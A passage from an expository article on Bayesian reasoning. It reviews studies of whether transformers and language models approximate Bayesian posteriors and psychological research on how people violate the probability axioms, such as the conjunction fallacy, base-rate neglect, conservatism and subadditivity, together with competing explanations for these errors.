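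A good score in these contests could come from a well-chosen prior as much as from a close approximation to the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for TabPFN's prior, and Prior Labs tuned the latest prior towards kinds of table that earlier versions handled badly. *Universal priors* (2026) uses simpler problems, where the exact answer is available, to compare a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator under priors that contain only two, five or ten possibilities. The gap was small compared with the exact estimator's own excess error. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trains transformers to produce the posterior over a statistical model's parameters, rather than only predictions.

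### Small networks tested against known posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues built four tasks in which the right answer is known exactly, and used them to compare different kinds of network:

- Matching: a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the partner of each new input. The exact answer divides the probability equally among the outputs still unused, so after 16 pairs, the remaining four get 1/4 each.
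- Hidden states: a system moves at random among five states that the network can't see, and each state emits one of five symbols with its own probabilities. The sequence begins with a description of these probabilities. A Bayesian keeps a credence for each state, updates it on each symbol, and then allows for the system's next move.
- Regression: the network sees six noisy examples of a weighted sum of three inputs and predicts a seventh.
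- Recall: the sequence lists 16 pairs of arbitrary symbols and then asks for the partners of some of them. This tests memory more than the weighing of evidence.

Memorising the training answers would not help. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, for example, and each sequence used a fresh one.

The main measure was the error in entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in a prediction. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. Transformers with about 2.7 million weights were off by an average of 0.003 bits in the matching task and 0.000075 bits in the hidden-state task. Two different predictions can have the same entropy, so the team also compared the full distributions, which matched closely. The regression task had a larger error, a KL divergence of 0.034 nats.

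The best hidden-state result came from a transformer tuned for that task. In the comparison between kinds of network, a transformer of almost the same size had an error about 650 times larger, though still small:

| Network | Matching, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
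| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Mamba and the LSTM, an older design, both process a sequence step by step and carry forward a fixed-size summary. Mamba can adjust what it keeps according to its input. The LSTM could keep track of which outputs were used up, but it failed when it had to update beliefs about a changing system or look up an earlier item. The log-loss theorem sets the same ideal for all four networks, so a network's design can determine whether it comes close.

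The tuned transformer was trained on sequences of 20 symbols, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise as strong evidence that the transformer learned a general updating rule. That is plausible, since the plain network's error stayed near 0.40. But the tuned transformer's error at 50 symbols is almost 400 times its error at 20, so its high precision holds only for sequences like those in training.

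Removing any single layer of the matching transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and later layers concentrated on the possibilities that the evidence had not ruled out. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), argues that training on log loss tends to produce this kind of structure.

Their claim is about what the networks predict, not about a posterior over the networks' weights. The tasks involve only a few kinds of inference, and the team leaves open whether large language models do anything similar.

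### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models also train on log loss, but their training data is text that people wrote, and nobody chose a prior. They can still learn from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that states Albert Einstein's and Mahatma Gandhi's nationalities and ends with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples.

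Their explanation starts from the fact that a document tends to keep to one subject and form. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is dealing with, which Xie's team treats as a hidden "concept". If the model has learned the distribution of text, its prediction is

P(next word | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

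This is a posterior predictive distribution, with the examples as evidence about the concept. If each example is half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one, ten examples divide the rival's odds by about 1,000, and the right concept dominates the prediction.

A list of examples differs from ordinary text, however. In a real biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still makes the best prediction if each example provides more information about the concept than the joins can obscure. The proof assumes that text comes from hidden-state systems like the one in Agarwal's task, that the model has learned their distribution exactly, and that the right concept is among those that generated the training text.

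They also generated artificial text of this kind and trained small networks on it. Transformers and LSTMs both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. The theory did not cover two of the findings. Larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training text no better, and the order of the examples affected the answers.

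This shows how in-context learning could arise, but real text is not a mixture of simple hidden-state systems. The equation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any probability distribution over text can be written as a mixture of concepts, even if the mixture contains only one. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires predictions that an experiment could contradict.

### The martingale test

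A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items, as with flips of the same coin. De Finetti proved that a predictor treats sequences of every length as exchangeable exactly when it predicts like a Bayesian with a prior over some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which means that a prediction does not change on average when the predictor conditions on its own simulated data.

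After three heads and one tail, the predictor puts the coin's chance of heads at 2/3. It then simulates one more flip. The flip comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the chance to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average prediction is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. It should not change, because a simulated flip contains no information about the coin. If a model instead predicted a 62% chance of heads after simulated heads and 58% after simulated tails, its average would fall from 67% to 61% with no new evidence.

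A predictor can pass the test and still make unreasonable predictions. The raw frequency of heads passes, since after three heads in four flips, 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4. But if the first flip lands heads, it gives tails a probability of zero on the next.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every experiment included all five. Their motivating example was a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. They gave each model some data, let it continue the sequence many times, and compared its drift with the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor.

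| Data | Items given | Items simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-like flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, but GPT-4 outside it for two of three biases |
| Coin-like flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

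Long runs are a hard test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short runs.

Falck and colleagues also checked how fast uncertainty shrinks. With four times as many coin flips, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias should roughly halve. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

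The results show that these models failed to treat the data as exchangeable, which is a defect for a company using them to simulate patients. But a coherent Bayesian can fail the same test. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a fair coin will replace this one after the next flip, should give heads a probability of 67% on the next flip and 58% on the one after. A language model may likewise be allowing for a change in the source of the data, and the test can't distinguish this from faulty updating.

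### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much accuracy they lose as a result. Suppose a model gives heads 60% when it receives the four flips in half of the possible orders and 73% when it receives them in the other half. The correct probability is 2/3, so predicting from a single order adds about 0.014 bits to the expected loss on average. Averaging the two predictions gives 66.5%, which adds almost nothing. They proved that averaging over orders never increases the expected loss, and that the reduction exactly equals the extra loss caused by depending on order.

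With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had a log loss 0.020 bits higher than an exact Bayesian's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. (The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to rule out enormous penalties.) These gaps are substantial for a predictor that has seen 256 flips, even though they are small next to the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair flip, because a Bayesian would know the coin's bias well by then. By a rough calculation, a Bayesian who used only about 30 of the flips would do as badly as the smaller model. Averaging the smaller model's predictions over different orderings of the flips brought it within about 0.002 bits of the Bayesian prediction.

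A simple frequency count would also predict well after 256 flips, so the team tried shorter prompts. After four flips, the averaged predictions were clearly closer to Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. The researchers also found activity inside Qwen2.5-7B that encodes the number of heads. The model uses this count as well as storing it, since transplanting the activity from one prompt to another shifted the prediction by 85% to 88% of the difference between the two prompts, while random transplants had almost no effect.

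The order effects come from position signals. When the team trained small transformers without them, as Müller's team had done, the order of the examples did not change the predictions. Language models need these signals because word order matters. Restarting the position signals at each example in Qwen2.5-7B cut the order effects on coin flips by a factor of 21 but slightly increased the loss. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, restarting them raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

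*From Drift to Coherence* tested Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions, having it answer each one repeatedly in a single list so that every answer became part of the prompt for the next. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with answers from separate chats reduced the drift, as did extra training that moved the model's early predictions closer to its later ones.

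The researchers treat the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their results make this hard to accept. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the settled answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the model directly. Using five starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.197, worse than the 0.107 from asking directly. Adding the extra training reduced the gap to 0.067, with 77% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that less drift does not guarantee better calibration.

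### What carries over to large language models

The log-loss theorem covers the first stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict text. The ideal result is a Bayesian predictor whose prior reflects whatever produced that text. For example, people who make up coin flips tend to switch between heads and tails too often, so a perfect predictor of their writing would expect those extra switches. The theorem does not apply to the further training that chatbots go through, which rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

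Even on synthetic tasks, a network may not learn the prior its designers intended. Suppose it trains on only two coins, with biases of 0.3 and 0.8. After three heads and one tail, a Bayesian who considers only these coins, and thinks them equally likely, gives the next flip a 72% chance of heads. One who thinks every bias equally likely gives it 67%. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied which of these two kinds of prior transformers learn, using three kinds of task. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like a Bayesian who expects only those tasks, while those trained on many behaved like one who expects the whole range from which the tasks came. At intermediate numbers, they began with the broader prior and switched to the narrower one as training went on, which made them worse at new tasks.

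Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising many separate tasks is more complicated than learning the general pattern, so a network memorises them only after enough training to make the gain in accuracy worthwhile. If large language models behave similarly, they may update well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on unfamiliar ones, while their predictions remain close to Bayesian on average over their training text.

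The small networks show that a transformer can learn to update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The tests on language models are harder to interpret, and they used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. If a model gives heads a 60% probability after three heads and one tail, it may be poorly approximating 2/3, the answer under a uniform prior. It may also be exactly right under a prior that favours fair coins, equivalent to starting with a uniform prior and having already seen two heads and two tails. Researchers could tell the difference in the small networks because they wrote the prior themselves, but with a language model they have to compare its answers to several related questions.

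## How people violate the probability axioms

Psychologists have compared people's judgements with probability theory since the 1960s and have found several errors that recur across topics and groups. Some errors violate the axioms because the credences a person holds at one time are inconsistent with each other, while others violate Bayes' rule because the person gives evidence too much or too little weight. Most psychologists agree that people give such answers, but they disagree about whether people reason with something other than probabilities or with probabilities that get distorted.

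### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known error violates the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described to 142 students an imaginary woman, Linda, who is 31, single and very bright, studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. 85% of the students chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

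Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways of making the mistake harder to commit, each with a new group:

| Version | People | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Replace "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
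| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Expertise in the subject did not help either. In five problems given to 103 doctors, an average of 91% broke the conjunction rule. For example, they ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis" in a patient with a blood clot in the lung.

People may read the question differently than the researchers intended. Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" could suggest that she is not a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors a similar problem about symptoms, 60 of the 62 they asked said they had not assumed that a patient with one symptom had no others. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that "probable" can also mean "plausible", and a feminist bank teller does make a more plausible story. This can't explain why people made the same error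 in a game that never used the word. Students chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does. This was the preference of 65% of the 125 students who played for real money and 62% of those who only imagined playing.

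Misreading probably explains part of the 85%. Experiments that rule out the main misreadings find error rates of 10% to 50%, according to a review in *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012). Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda problem with small payments for correct answers and found far fewer errors than the original study, and fewer still when people could discuss the question in groups of two or three.

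The wording of the question matters too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. This fell to 25% when they were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. Gigerenzer concluded from such results that many biases disappear when questions are about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, thinks this claim goes too far. Collins seems right, since Costello and Watts found conjunction fallacies in about half of people's judgements about ordinary Irish weather, with little difference between questions about probabilities and questions about numbers of days.

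Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates do not measure how often people make those errors in daily life. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

### Base rates and natural frequencies

In Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem, from the 1970s, a cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cab was Blue is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29, or 41%, so it was probably Green. The most common answer is 80%, which would be correct if the city had as many Blue cabs as Green ones.

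This is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is before considering the evidence. It breaks Bayes' rule, although the person's credences in "Blue" and "Green" may still sum to 1. Critics object that the share of cabs on the road is a good prior only if the two companies drive equally safely. In another version, the companies were the same size but Green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents, and the median answer fell to about 60%. So people use a base rate when they can see how it relates to the cause of an event, though still less than Bayes' rule requires.

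People make similar mistakes with medical problems. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, given that it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The answer is about 2% if the test never misses a case, which the question did not specify. Only 11 of the 60 gave roughly that answer, and nearly half said 95%.

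Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that these errors come from the format of the numbers. They gave students 15 such problems, stated either as probabilities or as natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people or things. In the cab problem, the witness would call 12 of every 15 Blue cabs and 17 of every 85 Green cabs "Blue", so 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports would be right. The counts already include the base rate, so the person doesn't have to multiply by it. With natural frequencies, correct answers rose from 16% to 46%. The gain can be larger for doctors. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, report that 16 of 24 doctors solved a screening problem with natural frequencies, compared with one of 24 with probabilities.

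The average effect is smaller. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the published version found that 24% of people solved the problems when they were stated in natural frequencies, compared with 4% when they were stated in probabilities. Weber's team found that many of those who failed with natural frequencies had converted them back into probabilities.

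Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that minds evolved to handle counts of cases. Others think counts help simply because they make it easy to see which group contains which. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports a study of 342 students in which counts helped mainly those who were good with numbers. This result is hard to reconcile with a built-in ability that people use without training.

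### Conservatism

Earlier experiments had found that people give evidence too little weight. Ward Edwards, who founded this line of research, described a typical experiment in 1968. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

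Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the eight reds and four blues multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The answer is 97%, but most people say 70% to 80%, and 70% would be right after a single red chip. Edwards called this underreaction to evidence conservatism. People make the opposite error in the cab problem, where they give the witness too much weight.

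The two findings can both be true because the coin toss makes the bags equally likely, so there is no uneven base rate to neglect. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people respond to how closely the sample resembles each bag, and here two-thirds of the sampled chips are red. By Bayes' rule, only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters, so four reds and no blues would be exactly as strong evidence as eight reds and four blues.

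Some conservatism may also be reasonable. If someone suspects the draws are not independent, a run of reds is weaker evidence than the formula implies. People may also have the right credence but avoid writing down extreme numbers.

### Subadditivity

By the additivity axiom, the probabilities of exclusive possibilities should add up to the probability that one of them is true. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people's separate estimates usually add up to more, a pattern called subadditivity. They asked 120 Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students gave an average of 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

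The students might have thought that the researchers mentioned cancer because it was especially likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler let each person's own phone number set the question. If it ended in 3, for example, the person estimated how many married couples in every hundred have exactly three children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average estimates for the ten digits added up to well over 100%.

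Their explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has a support of 4, the judged probability of natural causes is 6/10, or 60%. Listing heart disease and cancer brings more cases to mind and might raise the support for natural causes to 8, which would raise its probability to 8/12, or 67%. The formula also implies that the probabilities of a statement and its only alternative sum to 1, which Tversky and Koehler found to be true on average.

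Spelling out the possibilities an event includes can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability. *The samplr package* notes that people give lower probabilities when the question lists unlikely examples. Such a list may prompt them to search for rare cases that are hard to recall.

### Heuristics

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) sorts the explanations of these errors into three families: heuristics, probability theory with noise or sampling, and quantum models. The study gave people and a language model the same questions about an election.

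Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that people judge probabilities using heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer an easier question. With the representativeness heuristic, people judge the probability that Linda is a bank teller by how closely she resembles one. With the availability heuristic, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Students expected four pages of a novel to contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only about five seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

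In the Linda problem, average rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation for the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts describe studies in which people also committed it when judging imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotypes, and statements that combined facts about two different people.

### Noise that pulls estimates towards 50%

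Costello and Watts propose that people do follow probability theory but read their memories imperfectly. To estimate how often it rains, a person recalls a set of days and counts the rainy ones. With probability d, they misread a day, so that a dry day counts as rainy or a rainy day as dry. If the true proportion in memory is P, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.1, a proportion of 5% produces an average estimate of 14%, and 95% produces 86%, which resembles conservatism. Three mutually exclusive possibilities of 20% each get average estimates of 26%, which add up to 78%, while the statement that one of them is true gets 58%. The model therefore also predicts subadditivity, and the gap grows by d with each additional possibility. The average estimates for a statement and its negation still add up to 100%, because their errors are equal and opposite.

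Conjunction fallacies come from random variation around these averages. If cold, rainy days are nearly as common as cold days, random errors in recall will sometimes lead people to judge a cold, rainy day more likely than a cold day.

Costello and Watts tested the idea with combinations of estimates in which the noise should cancel. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which must equal 0. A day that is both cold and rainy counts twice in the first two terms and twice in the last two, and a day that is only one of them counts once in each pair. With d = 0.1, the model gives:

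| Weather | True proportion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 40% | 42% |
| Rainy | 50% | 50% |
| Cold and rainy | 30% | 34% |
| Cold or rainy | 60% | 58% |
| Cold and not rainy | 10% | 18% |

Three of the first four estimates are wrong, but 42 + 50 − 34 − 58 is still 0 because each estimate contains one d, and two estimates are added while two are subtracted. P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) should also be 0, but it comes to 18 + 34 − 42 = 10 percentage points because two estimates are added and only one is subtracted, which leaves one d.

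Costello and Watts asked 83 people for estimates about 12 pairs of weather conditions. The first combination of these estimates averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. Costello and Watts argue that there is no reason to expect heuristics to produce errors that cancel so closely.

But people can pass this test without following probability theory. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, point out that answering 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern across the combinations, though people don't do this, since their answers vary. A better alternative explanation is that people average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one for "and" and the same greater weight to the higher one for "or". With weights of 70% and 30%, someone who gives cold a 20% chance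 and rain an 80% chance would say 38% for "cold and rainy" and 62% for "cold or rainy". The combination is exactly 0, yet this person commits the conjunction fallacy whenever the two probabilities differ.

A second experiment, with 66 people, gave less clear results. The same combination averaged −3.9, and another that should also be 0 averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got −0.01, but each average alone is more than three standard errors from 0 if all 594 values are treated as independent, and values from the same person may not be. They also found that people with more noise committed the conjunction fallacy more often. However, they estimated each person's noise partly from the same conjunctions, so anyone who overrated conjunctions for any reason would have seemed noisy.

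The cancellation shows that people's errors follow a pattern. On average, people overestimate the probability of "and" statements about as much as they underestimate that of "or" statements, after accounting for their errors on the single statements. Because this holds for averages, every individual could still be incoherent.

The noise model has difficulty explaining the Linda problem. If both judgements are equally noisy, the error rate can't exceed 50%, because at worst the two estimates have the same average and each is equally likely to be higher. Costello and Watts later allowed more noise for conjunctions. With d = 0.1 for "bank teller" and 0.2 for "feminist bank teller", true values of 5% and 4% produce average estimates of 14% and 22%, so most people would make the error. But lowering the 4% to 1%, which might be right if we knew only the woman's age, still gives an average estimate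 of 21%. The model therefore also predicts the error in the version without the description, where almost nobody made it.

In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016), Crupi and Tentori also reject the noise explanation of this fallacy. They think people confuse how probable a statement is with how much the evidence supports it. In an experiment that Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo published in 2013, people learned that someone had a degree in violin performance. They tended to rate "is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" as more probable than "is an expert mountaineer", but adding "owns an umbrella" instead had much less effect. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so adding it barely lowers the probability, and the noise model therefore predicts more errors with the umbrella than with the music lessons.

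### Bayesian sampling

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards 50% as a sensible correction. They suppose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone at a fair who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off its stand might imagine a single throw, which succeeds. The proportion of successes is then 100%, but it would be foolish to feel certain. The sampler instead reports

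(successes + β) / (samples + 2β)

where β measures how strongly a prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. With β = 1, this is the formula for a coin of unknown bias, and one success in one sample gives 2/3.

The correction makes estimates more accurate. If every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the raw proportion from one sample has an average squared error of 0.167, compared with 0.056 for the corrected estimate.

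Starting every question with the same prior, centred on 50%, also makes the sampler's estimates incoherent, even though each is Bayesian on its own. After one imagined throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, the sampler gives 2/3 to "hit", 2/3 to "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 to "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The same prior can't be right for both "hit" and "hit and knocked off" unless every hit knocks the coconut off. A single prior over all the possible outcomes of a throw would keep the estimates coherent, provided that they all used the same samples.

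For simple statements, conjunctions and disjunctions, the sampler's average estimates are the same as those of the noise model with d = β / (samples + 2β), but the two models differ on conditional probabilities. Zhu and colleagues tested both models by asking 59 students about weather in England, using two pairs of descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The noise model predicted that four combinations of estimates would average 0 for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from 0, in the direction the sampler predicted. The sampler best fit the average answers of 40 students, and the noise model best fit those of 18.

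In another experiment, with 84 students and weather events that were less closely related, the sampler was the best-fitting model for 62% of the students. When the researchers compared the models on the full spread of each student's answers, the result depended on how many samples the models could use per judgement. The sampler did better when the limit was 17. With a higher limit, the models were about equal in the first experiment, and the noise model did better in the second. Sampling is a good candidate explanation, but these data don't establish that people do it.

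### Quantum models

Quantum models borrow the mathematics of quantum physics without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. In 2011, a team led by Jerome Busemeyer applied one to the conjunction fallacy. The model represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1 and each statement as a line at some angle to it. The judged probability of a statement is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that line. For a conjunction, the model projects the arrow onto one line and then projects the result onto the other.

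Suppose the line for "feminist" is 30° from the arrow and the line for "bank teller" is 80° from it, on the same side. Projecting the arrow directly onto the "bank teller" line gives a probability of cos² 80°, or 3%. Projecting it first onto the "feminist" line gives cos² 30°, or 75%, and projecting from there onto the "bank teller" line, 50° away, gives cos² 50°, or 41%. The conjunction therefore gets 0.75 × 0.41, or 31%. In this model, thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to think of her as a feminist bank teller.

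The order of the projections matters, so the model also predicts that the order of questions affects the answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did so after a question about Al Gore. However, a classical model can allow for the first question bringing new considerations to mind.

Some of the quantum model's predictions seem to be wrong. A second projection can't lengthen the arrow, so a conjunction can't be more probable than the statement the person considered first. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner's chances in a race, 48% ranked a conjunction above both of its parts. The model also implies that the probabilities of "feminist and bank teller" and "feminist and not bank teller" add up exactly to the probability of "feminist" if the person considers "feminist" first. People's estimates for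 such pairs usually add up to more than that. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, compared the two models in four experiments, and the results favoured the noise model.

### Where people come close to Bayes' rule

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked roughly 350 people to make everyday predictions, such as how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $60 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 18. The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. Human lifespans cluster around a typical value, so a good prediction for the 18-year-old is about 75 years, and the prediction for a man of 50 is only slightly higher. Film earnings have no typical size. If the prior for a film's total earnings T is proportional to 1/T^γ, and we observe the film at a random point in its earnings, the posterior median is 2^(1/γ) times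 the amount so far. With γ = 1.4, roughly the value for films, the best prediction for a film that has earned $60 million is about $98 million.

The median answers followed the appropriate pattern for most topics, although people overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday judgements follow optimal statistical principles.

Critics of such models, including Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, object that researchers can adjust the priors and likelihoods after seeing the results until almost any answer looks optimal. The objection is weak for films and lifespans, because the priors came from real records. It is stronger for a question about waiting on the telephone, where Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no records and inferred the prior from people's answers. A prior inferred this way counts as evidence only if it also predicts something else.

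The medians may also overstate what individuals know. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that a crowd could produce similar medians even if each member remembered only a couple of past cases. Griffiths, Stephan Lewandowsky and Michael Kalish later questioned the same people repeatedly and concluded that individuals knew more than a couple of cases.

People draw on experience in these tasks, whereas in the cab problem they have to do arithmetic with unfamiliar percentages. Good predictions about films don't show that the same people could apply Bayes' rule to a medical test.

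### Are the errors a good use of limited time?

Supporters of resource rationality argue that we should compare people with the best method available to someone with limited time and memory, not with a perfect Bayesian. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the brain can only access its posterior by drawing samples from it. If so, stopping after a few samples may be the best policy.

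Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is right 70% of the time. They imagine some cases and pick whichever option wins more often. One sample makes them right 58% of the time, three samples 61% and endless samples 70%. If each choice takes ten seconds plus one second per sample, a single sample earns the most correct answers per minute:

| Samples | Correct answers per minute, at 1 second per sample | At 0.1 seconds per sample |
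|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| 7 | 2.29 | 3.64 |

At a tenth of a second per sample, seven samples are best. The theory predicts that people should take more samples when each one takes less time or when more is at stake. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater cite experiments in which people chose the better option more consistently when the rewards were larger. The small payments in Charness's version of the Linda problem also seem to have helped. But in Tversky and Kahneman's dice game, real money made no noticeable difference.

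Some violations, such as the conjunction fallacy, are hard to defend as a way of saving effort. People can see that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers without imagining any cases. Someone who does imagine cases could use the same ones to judge both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". That would take less work than drawing a new set, and comparing the raw counts would never produce the fallacy. A defender of the effort-saving explanation could reply that noticing the logical relation also takes effort, but would then have to show that it takes more effort than it saves.

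The theory can't be refuted if researchers set the assumed effort per sample to fit the errors, since some value will make nearly any number of samples look best. A fair test would estimate that effort in one task and use it to predict the errors in another. Response times could also test the theory, because in the model that *Noise in Cognition* (2025) describes, the number of samples determines how long a person takes to answer. For questions of similar difficulty, slower answers should then be pulled less towards 50%. If they weren't, or if people kept making the same errors when they had plenty of time and a good reason to use it, limited sampling would be a poor explanation.

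## Whether language models' probabilities obey the axioms

Researchers test language models for coherence much as psychologists test people, by asking for the probabilities of related statements. Psychologists can usually assume that people's answers express their degrees of belief, at least roughly. But philosophers dispute whether language models have degrees of belief, and the models' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

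### Whether a language model has credences

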